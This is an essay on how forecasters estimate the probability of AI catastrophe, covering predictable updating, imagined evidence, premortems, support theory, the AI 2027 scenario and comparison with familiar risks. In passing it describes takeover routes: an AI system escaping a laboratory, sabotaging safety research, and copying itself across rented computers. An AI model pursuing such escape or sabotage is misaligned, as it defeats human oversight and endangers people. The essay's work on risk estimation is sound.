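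Her mistake could cost her money. She agrees today that if GPT-6 turns out scary smart, she'll sell a ticket for $30 that pays $100 in a catastrophe. At 20% she values the ticket at $20, so the deal looks like a $10 profit. When the model arrives and she goes to 50%, she values the ticket at $50 and has to hand it over for $30. (The example ignores the problem of collecting the winnings.)

Carlsmith argues that people should sometimes be able to predict which way they'll change their mind. Someone who is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election, and is about to open the newspaper, should be 99% sure that their confidence is about to rise. It will probably rise by one point, but there is a 1% chance that it will fall by ninety-nine, so the average of their possible future credences, weighted by probability, is still 99%. The forecaster at 42% is in the same position, with an 80% chance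 of rising to 50% and a 20% chance of dropping to 10%.

This rule about averages limits how strongly a forecaster can expect her worry to grow. Let p be her credence today and q the chance that it will someday be at least k times as high. Her credence is at least kp in the cases where that happens and at least zero in the others, so her average future credence is at least q × kp. That average must equal p, so q can't be more than 1/k. The limit also covers temporary rises, because she can imagine freezing her credence the first time it reaches kp, and the average must still equal p.

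Someone who estimates the risk at 1% should therefore think it at most 50% likely that their estimate will ever reach 2%, and at most 10% likely that it will ever reach 10%. The limit is much tighter for very small estimates. Carlsmith uses the example of 0.00002%, or one in five million, which he takes from the philosopher David Thorstad. Thorstad has since called even that too high, and doubts that it makes sense to estimate AI risk at all. Someone with this estimate can think there is at most a 1 in 50,000 chance that it will ever reach 1%. If they also think GPT-6 is more likely than not to be very impressive, they can't consistently plan to take the risk seriously once it is.

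The same goes for extreme pessimists. Someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe should see less than a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%.

Some growth in worry is fine, and Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace to show how much. You're in a boat, and you think there's an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8%. If there's no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. You expect to see no sign, and if you don't, your estimate will rise to 10%.

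An 80% chance of rising from 8% to 10% is the most the rule allows, because the rise is a factor of 1.25 and 1/1.25 is 80%. Carlsmith's original numbers have the same structure. Learning that the systems could be built would have taken him from 5.1% to 7.9%, a factor of about 1.54, and 1/1.54 is 65%, the chance he gave it. So he could have expected to become somewhat more worried as the systems approached. But he couldn't have expected their arrival alone to put him at, say, 30%, unless his 2021 estimate had been at least 19.5% (0.65 × 30%) or he had a reason to think that his later 30% would be an overreaction.

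People can misuse this rule to avoid changing their minds. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.00002%, then sees something frightening and feels drawn to 20%, might reason that such a jump should have had at most a one-in-a-million chance, and settle on a smaller number. Carlsmith thinks it's better to say "oops". The old estimate may have been far too low, and a person who made it up in a few seconds probably had no careful expectations about how it would change. Breaking the rule shows that two of a person's beliefs conflict, which is no reason to favour the older one.

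### Working backwards from imagined evidence

The statistician I. J. Good had a related idea decades earlier, which he called the device of imaginary results. The forum post *I need help* traces it to his book *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* and sets out the steps. You start with a claim you find very unlikely and a single clear alternative. You imagine more and more evidence for the claim until you'd be torn between the two. Then you work out how strong that evidence was and use it to calculate how likely you must have thought the claim was at the start.

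Suppose a woman says she can read minds. You imagine writing down a random digit, with cheating ruled out, and hearing her name it. A mind reader would nearly always be right and a guesser would be right one time in ten, so each success multiplies the odds of mind reading by about ten. If you would need ten successes in a row before you were torn between mind reading and luck, your starting odds must have been about one in ten billion, because ten successes multiply them by about ten billion. The physicist E. T. Jaynes gives this as his own figure for extrasensory perception in *Mrs Stewart’s telepathic powers*, a section of his textbook on probability.

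Like Carlsmith, Good asks people to consult their reaction to something that hasn't happened, then adjust today's probability to be consistent with it. This is a clever way to measure a belief that is too weak to feel, but it needs evidence whose strength you can calculate, and it's hard to think of any for AI catastrophe. Maria could imagine learning that an AI system had secretly copied itself out of a laboratory, and decide that this would leave her evenly torn over whether a catastrophe was coming. If she thinks the discovery is four times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one, she started at odds of one to four, or 20%. If she thinks it's ten times as likely, she started at 9%, and she has no good way to choose between four and ten.

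*I need help* describes this problem with one of Jaynes's exercises, which asks readers how strongly they believe that Julius Caesar existed. It first considers finding that Caesar's body was missing from an official tomb of the emperors, and puts the chance of that at about 2 in 350 if Caesar was real, based on a count of royal bodies missing from their graves. It then considers an independent Arab history of Rome that never mentions Caesar, but finds no way to put a number on that. A commenter adds that people tend to neglect how unlikely a claim was to begin with, so they feel torn too early and calculate too high a probability. Carlsmith's check may have the same bias, since vividly imagining a machine could easily make a person neglect their reasons for thinking the risk was low.

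The device seems to do better with ordinary statistical problems. *A Comparison of Two Elicitation Methods for a Prior Distribution* reports a simulation of estimating the success rate in a series of trials. A method based on Good's device appeared less sensitive to errors in people's answers than an older method. That's mildly encouraging, but the simulation used a model of human error instead of real people's answers.

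Jaynes uses the case of Mrs Stewart to show another way that imagined evidence can mislead. In a reported experiment, she guessed 9,410 cards correctly out of 37,100, more than 25 standard deviations above the roughly 7,420 expected by chance. If luck and telepathy were the only possible explanations, this would be overwhelming evidence for telepathy. Jaynes still didn't believe she was telepathic, because he could think of many other explanations, such as a hidden mirror, careless records or fraud, and he found each more likely. More impressive results would only have made him more confident that somebody had made a mistake or cheated.

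If Maria imagines a news report about an escaped AI system and feels unmoved, she may be doubting the report rather than the danger. Perhaps she suspects that the company staged the escape or that the journalist misunderstood a test. For the exercise to work, she has to imagine knowing that the story is true, and most people won't do that unless told to.

Statisticians now use computers to do something similar, called a prior predictive check. Before looking at any data, they choose a prior, their starting beliefs about the unknown quantities in a model, and have the computer generate fake data from it. If a model of adult heights keeps producing people four metres tall, the statistician knows that the prior is bad, even if each number in it looked reasonable. *The virtue of fake universes* (2019) describes the results as a large set of made-up universes. In each, the statistician knows the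 truth and can see what the analysis would have concluded.

A forecaster can do this on paper by imagining 1,000 futures generated from Carlsmith's numbers. The powerful systems exist by 2070 in 650 of them, and about 51 of those 650 end in catastrophe. She can then ask whether she believes that the other 599 would turn out all right. This is the same division as before, but it may be easier to judge as a count of futures than as a conditional probability.

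The statistician, though, can draw on experience that she lacks. *Flexible Prior Elicitation via the Prior Predictive Distribution* (2020) notes that the person building a model can often be assumed to know the subject well. Someone who has seen thousands of adults knows at once that none are four metres tall, but nobody has seen even one world with these AI systems in it, let alone 650. Even in ordinary statistics, the value of turning expert judgement into priors is still uncertain. Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2021) complain in *Prior knowledge elicitation* that the field lacks convincing success stories and that testing its methods on real experts is slow and expensive.

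### Which reaction to trust

Carlsmith raised his 5% estimate because he considered how afraid he expected to feel later. For years he wasn't viscerally worried about AI at all. When he first heard about the risk in 2013, he laughed, and after the arguments had convinced him, he still looked at farmland from a bus and wondered whether he was supposed to picture it covered in computers. He used to treat this calm as a sign that the arguments might be wrong, so if he had checked his 5% against how he felt at the time, he might well have lowered it.

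He trusts the later feeling for two reasons. His future self will have seen more evidence, and he thinks people don't really take some things in until those things are close. Young men going to war may know that the trenches will be horrible and that friends will die, but they don't feel it until they get there. Everyone knows they'll die, yet people learn something when a doctor shows them the scans. He says that a journalist may have the right casualty count, but that he trusts the soldier to know what a casualty means.

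The first reason is good, but it depends on evidence the forecaster doesn't have yet. The second seems weaker than Carlsmith suggests. A probability is much more like the journalist's count than the soldier's knowledge. The soldier has learned how bad a casualty is, which doesn't help him estimate how many there will be. The patient was always certain to die someday, and the scans mostly change when he expects it and how it feels. These examples show that people at a distance underestimate how terrible something will be, but Carlsmith needs to show that they underestimate how likely it is.

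The phrase "more than 8% scared" has the same problem. An 8% chance is about one bullet in a revolver with twelve chambers. If somebody pointed that revolver at your family, you'd rightly be terrified. So he should expect to be very scared even if his original 8% estimate was right, and his fear alone can't show that it was too low.

He could avoid this problem by imagining a lottery device like the one Yudkowsky compared with the collider. If he'd rather live with a device that has an 8% chance of causing the same catastrophe than with these AI systems, ignoring any good the systems might do, he probably puts the AI risk above 8%. This question is harder to answer than "how scared would I be?", but the answer is about probability.

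Carlsmith also gives examples from AI, which are more relevant here. He expected language models to improve quickly, but some part of him was still surprised when he tried the new ones. In April 2023 he saw a paper in which 25 AI characters, living in a village like the one in the computer game The Sims, organized a Valentine's Day party. When he looked at the picture, it felt more likely to him that we are living in a simulation ourselves. Yet a year earlier he would have been very confident that he'd someday see something like this, so he had learned almost nothing new. He concludes that his feelings hadn't reflected what he already knew.

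That might be right, but the later feeling could also be the mistaken one. Carlsmith struggles to say what made the paper so different from the original game, and wonders whether it was just that the characters were cute and human-like. If a cute picture can change how likely a simulation feels, meeting a frightening machine could make a catastrophe feel more likely than it is.

He raises the strongest example against his own argument, a person with a flying phobia. Suppose she puts the chance of a crash at one in a million while she's at home, and knows that once she's in her seat it will feel like one in twenty. By the rule about averages, those two numbers can't both be right. But she should expect the later feeling to be wrong and ignore it, rather than raise her estimate at home. The rule only applies to future beliefs that you have reason to trust, so you can't use it to work out which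 beliefs those are.

Carlsmith calls this a judgement call. He says he generally trusts his future self's views about the future more than his current ones, but that someone who knows they have a bias should think things through in advance.

The flyer's fear is useless as evidence because she'd feel it on every plane, safe or not. A forecaster can check her own fear for the same fault by imagining two equally capable AI systems. In this scenario, researchers have shown beyond reasonable doubt that the first has no wish for power, and nobody knows what the second wants. If both frighten her equally, she's reacting to their capability, which her estimate already assumes. If only the second frightens her, her fear at least responds to something that affects the risk.

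People may also never feel the fear they predict. Carlsmith notes that they often react surprisingly little when AI does something they had expected to find alarming, such as winning at chess or passing a two-hour coding interview in four minutes. Sometimes this is reasonable, because the feat is weaker evidence than they had thought. But sometimes they react little because they had imagined it happening in a stranger world, and their daily lives are still the same when it happens. He adds that people get used to things fast.

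He wants to treat calm and fear alike, so if his future self looks at an advanced system and isn't scared, he'll count that as evidence that he was too scared before. This is fair, and it stops the check from only ever raising estimates. But calm can also come from habit, as it does for a factory worker who has spent ten years beside a saw that is as dangerous as it was on his first day. If AI improves gradually, people may never have a fresh reaction to it, because they'll meet each system when they're already used to the one before. Trusting the reaction up close could then make their estimates too low.

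Carlsmith chose GPT-6 as his example when it was still years away, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Anyone who wrote down in 2023 how they expected to react can now compare that with their actual reaction. Suppose a forecaster gave an 80% chance that GPT-6 would be scary smart, and predicted that her estimate of AI risk would be 50% if it was and 10% if it wasn't. She tries it, agrees that it's scary smart, and finds that her estimate is 15%. Using 15% in the original calculation would have made her overall estimate 14% instead of 42% (0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 10%). She may have overestimated her fear, become used to AI, or heard good news about safety research since then, and she'd need to work out which before deciding that 14% was the better number. It would help if she had also written down what "scary smart" meant, because it's easy to decide after using a model for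 a week that it isn't scary smart.

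## Supposing the catastrophe has already happened

In a premortem, someone estimating AI risk supposes that the catastrophe has already happened and explains how it came about, rather than imagining an encounter with a dangerous AI system whose outcome is still unknown. This can uncover routes to disaster that the estimate left out. But explaining a disaster also tends to make it seem more likely, even when the explanation contains nothing new.

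### From plans to probabilities

The premortem comes from project management, and the psychologist Gary Klein (2007) describes it in *Performing a Project Premortem*. After a team has heard the plan for a project, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Working alone for a few minutes, everybody writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, especially the ones they'd normally be too polite to mention. They take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until they have recorded them all. The project manager then looks through the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

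One team was working on software for planning military air campaigns. During the premortem, a member who had been silent throughout a long kickoff meeting said that one of the algorithms wouldn't easily fit on the laptops in the field, so users would wait hours for results. The developers turned out to have a shortcut already, but they had been reluctant to bring it up. The premortem helped here by making it safe to speak, a benefit that doesn't apply to a forecaster working alone.

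The instructions matter too. McDermott (2023), who writes about running premortems at the research organization MITRE, suggests describing a crystal ball that shows the failure but not its cause. People get two minutes to write down causes, which have to be more specific than "budget, time, or management". In a premortem about AI, "misalignment" and "the race with China" would also be too vague.

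*Murphyjitsu* describes CFAR's version, which one person can do alone:

1. Choose a goal and write a plan for it, with concrete steps and deadlines.
2. Imagine a message from the future reporting that the plan failed, and notice how surprised you are.
3. Unless you're shocked, explain the failure, considering your own habits as well as outside events.
4. Find one action that would prevent that failure and add it to the plan.
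5. Imagine that the new plan has failed too, and repeat until failure would shock you.

Someone who plans to go running before work might not be surprised to hear that she'd given up by March. The obvious explanation is that it rained and she stayed in bed, so she arranges to meet a friend outside. She then imagines that she gave up anyway, and thinks of another possible reason, her bad knee.

Asking people to be pessimistic seems to work less well. CFAR cites an experiment in which 37 psychology students estimated how long their theses would take if everything went as badly as possible. Their average estimate was 48.6 days, but they took an average of 55.5.

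A forecaster can't fix a probability this way. Her premortem gives her a list of routes to the catastrophe, but she still has to decide how likely each one is and whether her estimate already includes it. Mistakes also do more harm in her case. If the worry about the laptops had been wrong, the team would have wasted an afternoon checking it. But each route she adds raises her estimate, and nobody will tell her if that route could not have led to the catastrophe.

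Suppose Maria does a premortem on her 16% chance of AI takeover by 2070. She first writes that companies ignored warnings because they were afraid of losing to a rival. That's one way for people to fail to stop a dangerous system, so her 40% for that step should already cover it, and adding it would count it twice. She then writes that a dictator ordered his AI systems to seize control of other countries, and they did. Her second step covers only systems that seek power nobody meant them to have, so her 16% doesn't include this route. She should add it only if she wants her number to include takeovers that somebody ordered.

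Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 90% would start the premortem by supposing that it is 2071 and people are still in charge, and then explain how that happened.

### What premortems do in experiments

Klein writes that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%", citing a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. Collins points out in *The premortem* that the study found something weaker. People who explained an event as something that had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons than people who explained it as something that might happen. The researchers didn't assess the quality of the reasons, so the study can't show that more of them were correct. For the same reason, it doesn't support CFAR's description that people thought of "more plausible paths".

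The study also varied whether the event was in the past or the future, and certainty seems to have mattered more than the date. So a forecaster can probably just suppose that a takeover is certain to happen, without picturing herself looking back from 2071.

Another early experiment did look at quality. Rollier and Turner (1992), in *Creativity in Strategic Planning*, recruited 64 people with an average of 20 years in business. Each wrote two plans, one for a future that might happen and one for a future described as already past. They wrote an average of 15.0 planning statements when looking back, about 11% more than the 13.5 they wrote when looking forward. Two retired planning executives rated the statements and found no difference in average quality, which is mildly encouraging because it suggests the extra ideas weren't padding. But the two judges agreed only weakly, and the imagined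 futures were successes rather than catastrophes.

The best evidence that premortems find real problems comes from Gallop and Bischoff (2016), whose study Collins describes. They gave 101 experienced programme managers and engineers a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Teams using premortems did better than teams using ordinary brainstorming, finding more risks that an expert panel judged both creative and plausible. The researchers had based the plan on a real project, so the panel could also check which teams had predicted the surprises that project ran into, which nobody can do for AI takeover. The premortem teams did better on that check too.

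Most other studies measure confidence. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence* (2010), Veinott, Klein and Wiggins had 178 students assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, using one of five methods. According to Collins, a premortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or only cons. When the students then suggested solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group. Lowering confidence is useful if people start out overconfident. But the study didn't test whether the plan would work, so we don't know whether the lower confidence was more accurate.

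A small newer trial added a group who imagined success. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, gave 53 students a university's plan for responding to a security breach, which required everyone to change their email password within five days. Some students explained why the plan had completely failed, some explained why it had completely succeeded, and the rest did an unrelated task. Explaining failure lowered confidence by 0.81 standard deviations compared with the other groups, which is a large effect. Explaining success made no reliable difference compared with the unrelated task.

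*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports much larger studies, in which a total of 2,345 people predicted basketball playoffs and fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems again lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining a good result. But people tended to blame the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather, and were no more likely to do something about it, such as research the question or update their prediction.

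A forecaster who supposes that her 1% was much too low could make the same mistake. She might blame a freak accident that nobody could have predicted, when in fact she chose one of her inputs carelessly. It seems worth requiring at least one explanation that begins with "I was wrong about".

### Why an explained event seems more likely

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who learn how something turned out overestimate how predictable it was. In his experiments, described in MediaCat's *I knew it all along*, 547 people read about events with four possible outcomes. When he told people that a particular outcome had happened, they rated it about 11 percentage points more likely on average. This held whether or not the outcome had really happened. Scientific American's *The perils of hindsight judgment* adds that people didn't notice the effect on their judgement.

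Imagining an outcome seems to be enough to make people think it more likely, even when they know it is imaginary, as they do in a premortem. Shortly before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning rated his victory as more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did, although neither group had learned anything new about the election.

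Derek Koehler reviewed studies like this in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991). He concluded that treating a claim as true for a task makes people more confident in it afterwards. While they suppose it's true, they frame the whole problem around it, interpret ambiguous evidence in its favour, and stop looking for alternatives. Some of this persists after the task ends. A premortem has the same structure and works for the same reason, because supposing that the disaster has happened stops people from arguing about whether it will.

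Amos Tversky and Koehler later proposed support theory, in a 1994 paper of that name, which explains why listing routes has a similar effect. They suggested that people judge descriptions of events, and that each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. If s(A) is the support for A and s(B) is the support for its alternative, the judged probability of A is:

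s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Splitting a description into parts usually increases its support, because the parts remind people of possibilities they'd overlooked or make them more noticeable. "Natural causes" covers the same deaths as "heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause", but the longer description brings more causes to mind.

In one of their experiments, Stanford students estimated the chance that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a given cause. Some judged broad categories, and others judged the parts. For natural causes, the parts were heart disease (22% on average), cancer (18%) and other natural causes (33%). For unnatural causes, they were accidents (32%), homicide (10%) and other unnatural causes (11%).

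| Cause of death | Judged as one category | Sum of the parts | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 58% | 73% | 92% |
| Unnatural | 32% | 53% | 8% |

Splitting the categories raised both totals. The estimate for natural causes became more accurate, while the estimate for unnatural causes rose from four times too high to almost seven times too high. A forecaster whose estimate rises after she lists the routes to an AI takeover can't tell from the rise alone whether her estimate has become more or less accurate.

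Splitting a catastrophe into separate routes, any of which would be enough, therefore tends to have the opposite effect on the estimate from splitting it into steps that must all happen, as Carlsmith did. People can probably get the answer they want by choosing how to split the question, so anyone who wants an impartial estimate should try both ways.

### A very detailed catastrophe

*AI 2027* is close to a ready-made premortem. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published this story about the next few years in 2025, with separate numerical forecasts to support it. In the story, AI systems come close to automating all programming in early 2027, and China steals the leading American company's model. Within about a year, the systems have improved themselves until they're far better than the best humans at every intellectual task. The company finds signs that its AI is sabotaging safety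 research, and a committee votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, the company doesn't slow down, and by 2030 the AI systems control nearly everything and kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company slows down a little and is lucky.

Eli Lifland, one of the writers, discussed the scenario in August 2026 on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, in the episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. He said the group wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, and acknowledged that vaguer claims are more likely to be true. For example, the writers made themselves choose specific goals for the AI systems, and he recalled giving that guess perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. But he said a scenario feels "more pressing or real" to readers than an abstract argument.

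Adding detail to a story can make it feel more likely even though it makes the story less probable. Suppose a reader thinks there's a 20% chance of an AI takeover, and a 15% chance that the systems would have the goals in the story if it happened. A takeover with those goals then has a 3% chance. If half of such takeovers would involve a biological weapon, the chance falls to 1.5%, and if one in ten of those would happen in 2030, it falls to 0.15%. Yet she may finish the story feeling that her 20% was too low. Experiments by Maguire and colleagues suggest that reading someone else's account could affect her more than writing her own.

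Dismissing the possibility of a takeover because one detail seems silly is just as much of a mistake. Someone who finds the biological weapon far-fetched has reason to doubt that ending, but Lifland says that once everyone relies on AI systems with the wrong goals, the outcome doesn't depend on the weapon. The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, adds that however the future turns out, it will contain many unlikely details.

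Lifland gives an example of why choosing the most likely event at every point doesn't make a realistic story. If there's a 3% chance each month that something really strange happens, a writer who always chooses the most likely event gets a completely normal future. But over three years, the chance of at least one strange event is about 67% (1 − 0.97³⁶). He thinks the group probably should have included more strange events, though he recognizes that critics would have attacked each one.

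A reader can use the scenario to find routes to catastrophe she'd missed without judging how likely the story itself is. If she'd never considered that AI systems might sabotage the research meant to control them, she can ask how likely such sabotage is in general, ignoring details such as the committee, the theft and the year 2030.

### A survey before and after a talk

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) is the closest thing to an experiment on how hearing about AI extinction changes estimates. In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

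About 180 people came, and 89 answered the survey both before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that AI companies proceeded largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, such as 5–20% or 40–60%. The median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%. The average, calculated from the middle of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people didn't change their answer, but 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

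| How much they had heard about AI risk before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One person had heard nothing at all.)

This pattern could mean that newcomers were hearing good arguments for the first time, while people who already knew them had less to learn. It could equally mean that newcomers were seriously picturing human extinction for the first time, while the others had got used to it. Everybody heard the arguments and the vivid claim together, from the same speaker, and there was no comparison group.

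Kestin and Soares think people really were updating their beliefs, because those whose estimates changed also tended to become more confident. But according to Koehler's review, explanation alone would produce the same result, since supposing something is true makes people more confident in it. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to agree with the talk, and that the audience had chosen to come to an event with an alarming title. People also reported how much they'd heard before the event only once it was over, when an hour of discussion might have changed what "a great deal" meant to them.

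Your current credence should equal the average of the credences you expect to have later. A newcomer who expected the talk to raise her estimate by 12 points should have raised it beforehand or planned to ignore some of the rise. A single talk doesn't show that anybody broke this rule, because the whole room might have heard the same unexpectedly good argument. It would be more suspicious if newcomers' estimates reliably rose after pessimists' talks and fell after optimists' talks.

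To separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of vividness, researchers could randomly assign people to hear the arguments in dry language, a frightening story with no arguments, or an equally vivid talk about AI going well. They could then ask everyone again three months later, when the images would probably have faded more than the reasons.

### Explaining the good outcome as carefully

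The usual remedy is to explain the opposite outcome too. Koehler's review found that this could reduce the effect of explaining only one outcome. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, found that explaining any plausible alternative helped, even if it wasn't the opposite.

Suppose Ben puts the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 10%. He sets a timer for ten minutes, imagines that it is 2100 and the takeover has happened, and tries to explain how. Perhaps companies let their AI systems train the next generation, and the systems passed on goals that nobody had noticed. Perhaps governments put AI systems in command of their armies because they were afraid that rivals would do it first. Or perhaps a stolen system earned money online and copied itself onto more and more rented computers, until nobody could find every copy. Ben had never thought about the last two, so 10% now feels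 too low, and if he had to give a number, he'd say 18%.

He resets the timer and explains why people are still in charge in 2100. Perhaps an AI accident in 2031 killed several hundred people, and governments responded with strict licensing, as they do for aircraft. Perhaps researchers learned to read what AI systems were planning, and insurers refused to cover any company that didn't check. Or perhaps the most useful systems never developed aims of their own. Ben notices that the accident would have closed off one of his routes to disaster, because generals who had just watched an AI system go wrong would hesitate to put one in charge of an army. His number drops to 12%.

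In support theory's terms, he began with one unit of support for a takeover and nine against it. The first explanation doubled the support for a takeover, giving 2/11, or 18%. The second raised the support against it from 9 to about 14.5, giving 2/16.5, or 12%. If the second had also doubled the support on its side, he'd be back at 10%. None of these numbers is clearly better than the others, since they all reflect how much he happened to think of in ten minutes. But he has learned that his estimate depends heavily on whether a smaller disaster comes first and whether governments respond to it. He can look for evidence about that, for example in how governments responded to accidents with other technologies.

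Giving both outcomes ten minutes doesn't guarantee that they'll have equal influence. In the password study by Keysor and colleagues, explaining failure changed people's confidence, but explaining success didn't. That may be because the students already expected the plan to work, so success gave them nothing new to consider. It could also be because success is harder to explain, just as it's easier to find the cause of a house fire than to explain why a house didn't burn down. A safe 2100 might be hard to explain for the same reason, since it could depend on thousands of engineers and officials each preventing something nobody hears about.

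*AI 2027* ran into this difficulty. Lifland says the team spent a while trying to write a good ending that didn't rely on solving the alignment problem during a pause of only two or three months, and couldn't find one that seemed realistic. He thinks this was informative, because it showed how much countries would have to cooperate to allow a longer pause. He may be right, but the team may also have struggled because catastrophes make better plots. A forecaster who can't picture the good outcome should try to name what is blocking her as a claim she can investigate, such as "No government would agree to inspections." Otherwise, her difficulty is more evidence about her imagination than about the future.

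The number of reasons also matters. Sanna and Schwarz (2004), in *Integrating Temporal Biases*, asked students to list either three or twelve thoughts about succeeding or failing in a real exam. Students who had to list twelve ways to fail were more confident than those who listed three, because twelve are hard to think of and people treat the difficulty as evidence that failure is unlikely. Ben should therefore ask himself for the same small number of explanations on each side, and stop before he's straining to find them.

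He also shouldn't assume that two careful explanations deserve equal weight. He could spend ten minutes explaining how his local football club won the Champions League by 2100 and another ten explaining how it didn't, and the first might well be the better story. CFAR speculates, only half seriously, that people are good at explaining failures because their ancestors sometimes had to make excuses to an angry chief. If so, Ben's ability to explain a catastrophe is very weak evidence that it will happen.

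## Setting the estimate beside a familiar risk

Ben's estimate rose from 10% to 18% after his first explanation and fell to 12% after his second, and he had little idea which number was best. He could also test his estimate against a risk whose size he can look up, such as dying in a car accident or by lightning. If his estimate implies that human extinction is less likely than his own death by lightning, and he doesn't believe that, he should change it. This check doesn't require him to imagine or explain anything, but the familiar risk may also influence his answer.

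### Putting both risks on the same scale

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. A forecaster might compare 10% with the risk of dying in a car accident, which a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* puts at 1 in 100 over a lifetime. The two figures can't be compared directly, because the AI figure covers ten years and the car figure covers about eighty.

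The figures also describe different events, because extinction kills everybody and a car accident kills a particular person. Extinction would kill the forecaster too, so she can compare her chances of dying from each in the next ten years. The table does this by spreading the lifetime risks evenly over eighty years. The institute has used the lightning figure in its own research.

| Cause of death | Risk as usually stated | Chances in a million over ten years |
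|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from AI | 10% in ten years | 100,000 |
| Car accident | 1 in 100 over a lifetime | 1,300 |
| Lightning | 1 in 300,000 over a lifetime | 0.4 |

On these numbers, AI is about eighty times as likely as a car accident to kill her in the next ten years. She can first ask whether AI seems like the bigger danger, and then whether it seems eighty times as big. She may think it's bigger, but only twice as big.

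She could compare yearly risks instead. Humanity survives the decade only if it survives every year, so if the yearly risk r is constant, (1 − r)¹⁰ = 0.9. That makes r about 1.05%, or 1 in 95. Dividing 10% by ten gives almost the same answer, but this shortcut fails for large risks. A 90% risk over ten years is 20.6% a year, while dividing by ten gives 9%.

A yearly figure can mislead because the risk from AI probably isn't constant. Someone who accepts 10% for the decade may think the risk is tiny next year and much larger in the ninth year. She shouldn't reject the 10% just because 1 in 95 sounds absurd to her for next year.

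An estimate of AI risk can depend heavily on the period it covers. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, describes a project that brought together 22 people, some worried about AI and some sceptical. The worried group put the risk by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%, a 250-fold difference. But for a broader set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, the worried group gave 40% and the sceptics gave 30%. At a constant yearly rate, 30% over 1,000 years would mean about 2.7% by 2100. So the sceptics seem to expect most of the danger after 2100, unless the broader outcomes account for the difference. Comparing one group's estimate for 2100 with the other's for the next 1,000 years would be almost uninformative.

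*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) advises against comparing risks written as "1 in 500" and "1 in 700", because some readers see the larger number and think the second risk is higher. Writing them as "2,000 in a million" and "1,400 in a million" avoids this problem.

People also misjudge familiar risks. *Judged frequency of lethal events*, by Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues, reports experiments in which people overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. They also exaggerated the toll of particular causes, which the researchers attribute partly to how much people hear about them and how memorable they are. Suppose a forecaster believes lightning kills 1 person in 10,000 and judges AI extinction ten times as likely, or 1 in 1,000. She then looks up lightning and finds the figure is 1 in 300,000. Keeping the "ten times"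 would give her 1 in 30,000. But she made the comparison using her mistaken figure, so 1 in 1,000 may be closer to what she believes. It's better to look up the familiar risk before making the comparison.

### What happened when the public saw other risks

The most important experiment on this kind of comparison came out of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In the tournament, the institute asked 89 superforecasters (people with an excellent record of forecasting events up to about two years ahead) and 80 experts about threats to humanity. It also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% from any cause and 2% from AI.

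The researchers then gave the same group a different version of the questions, which listed ten probabilities for comparison, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). People answered by filling in X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median for extinction from any cause was now 1 in 15 million. For AI it was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower than the earlier median of 2%. In coin flips, the median for AI went from between five and six heads in a row to about twenty-five.

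None of the ten examples contained information about AI, so it's hard to see how they could justify such a change. But we can't conclude that the comparison with lightning caused it. The researchers also changed the answer format when they added the examples. And people were answering for a second time, so they may have taken the new list as a hint that their first answers were too high. Without a group that saw the examples and still answered in percentages, we can't tell how much each change contributed.

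The answer format alone could have had a large effect on the estimates. Someone who thinks AI extinction is "very unlikely" may write 1% or 2% because those are the smallest whole percentages. If they have to answer in the form "1 in X", the same person can express the same feeling by typing a long row of zeros. In that case, we can't learn much from either answer about the probability they had in mind, if they had one.

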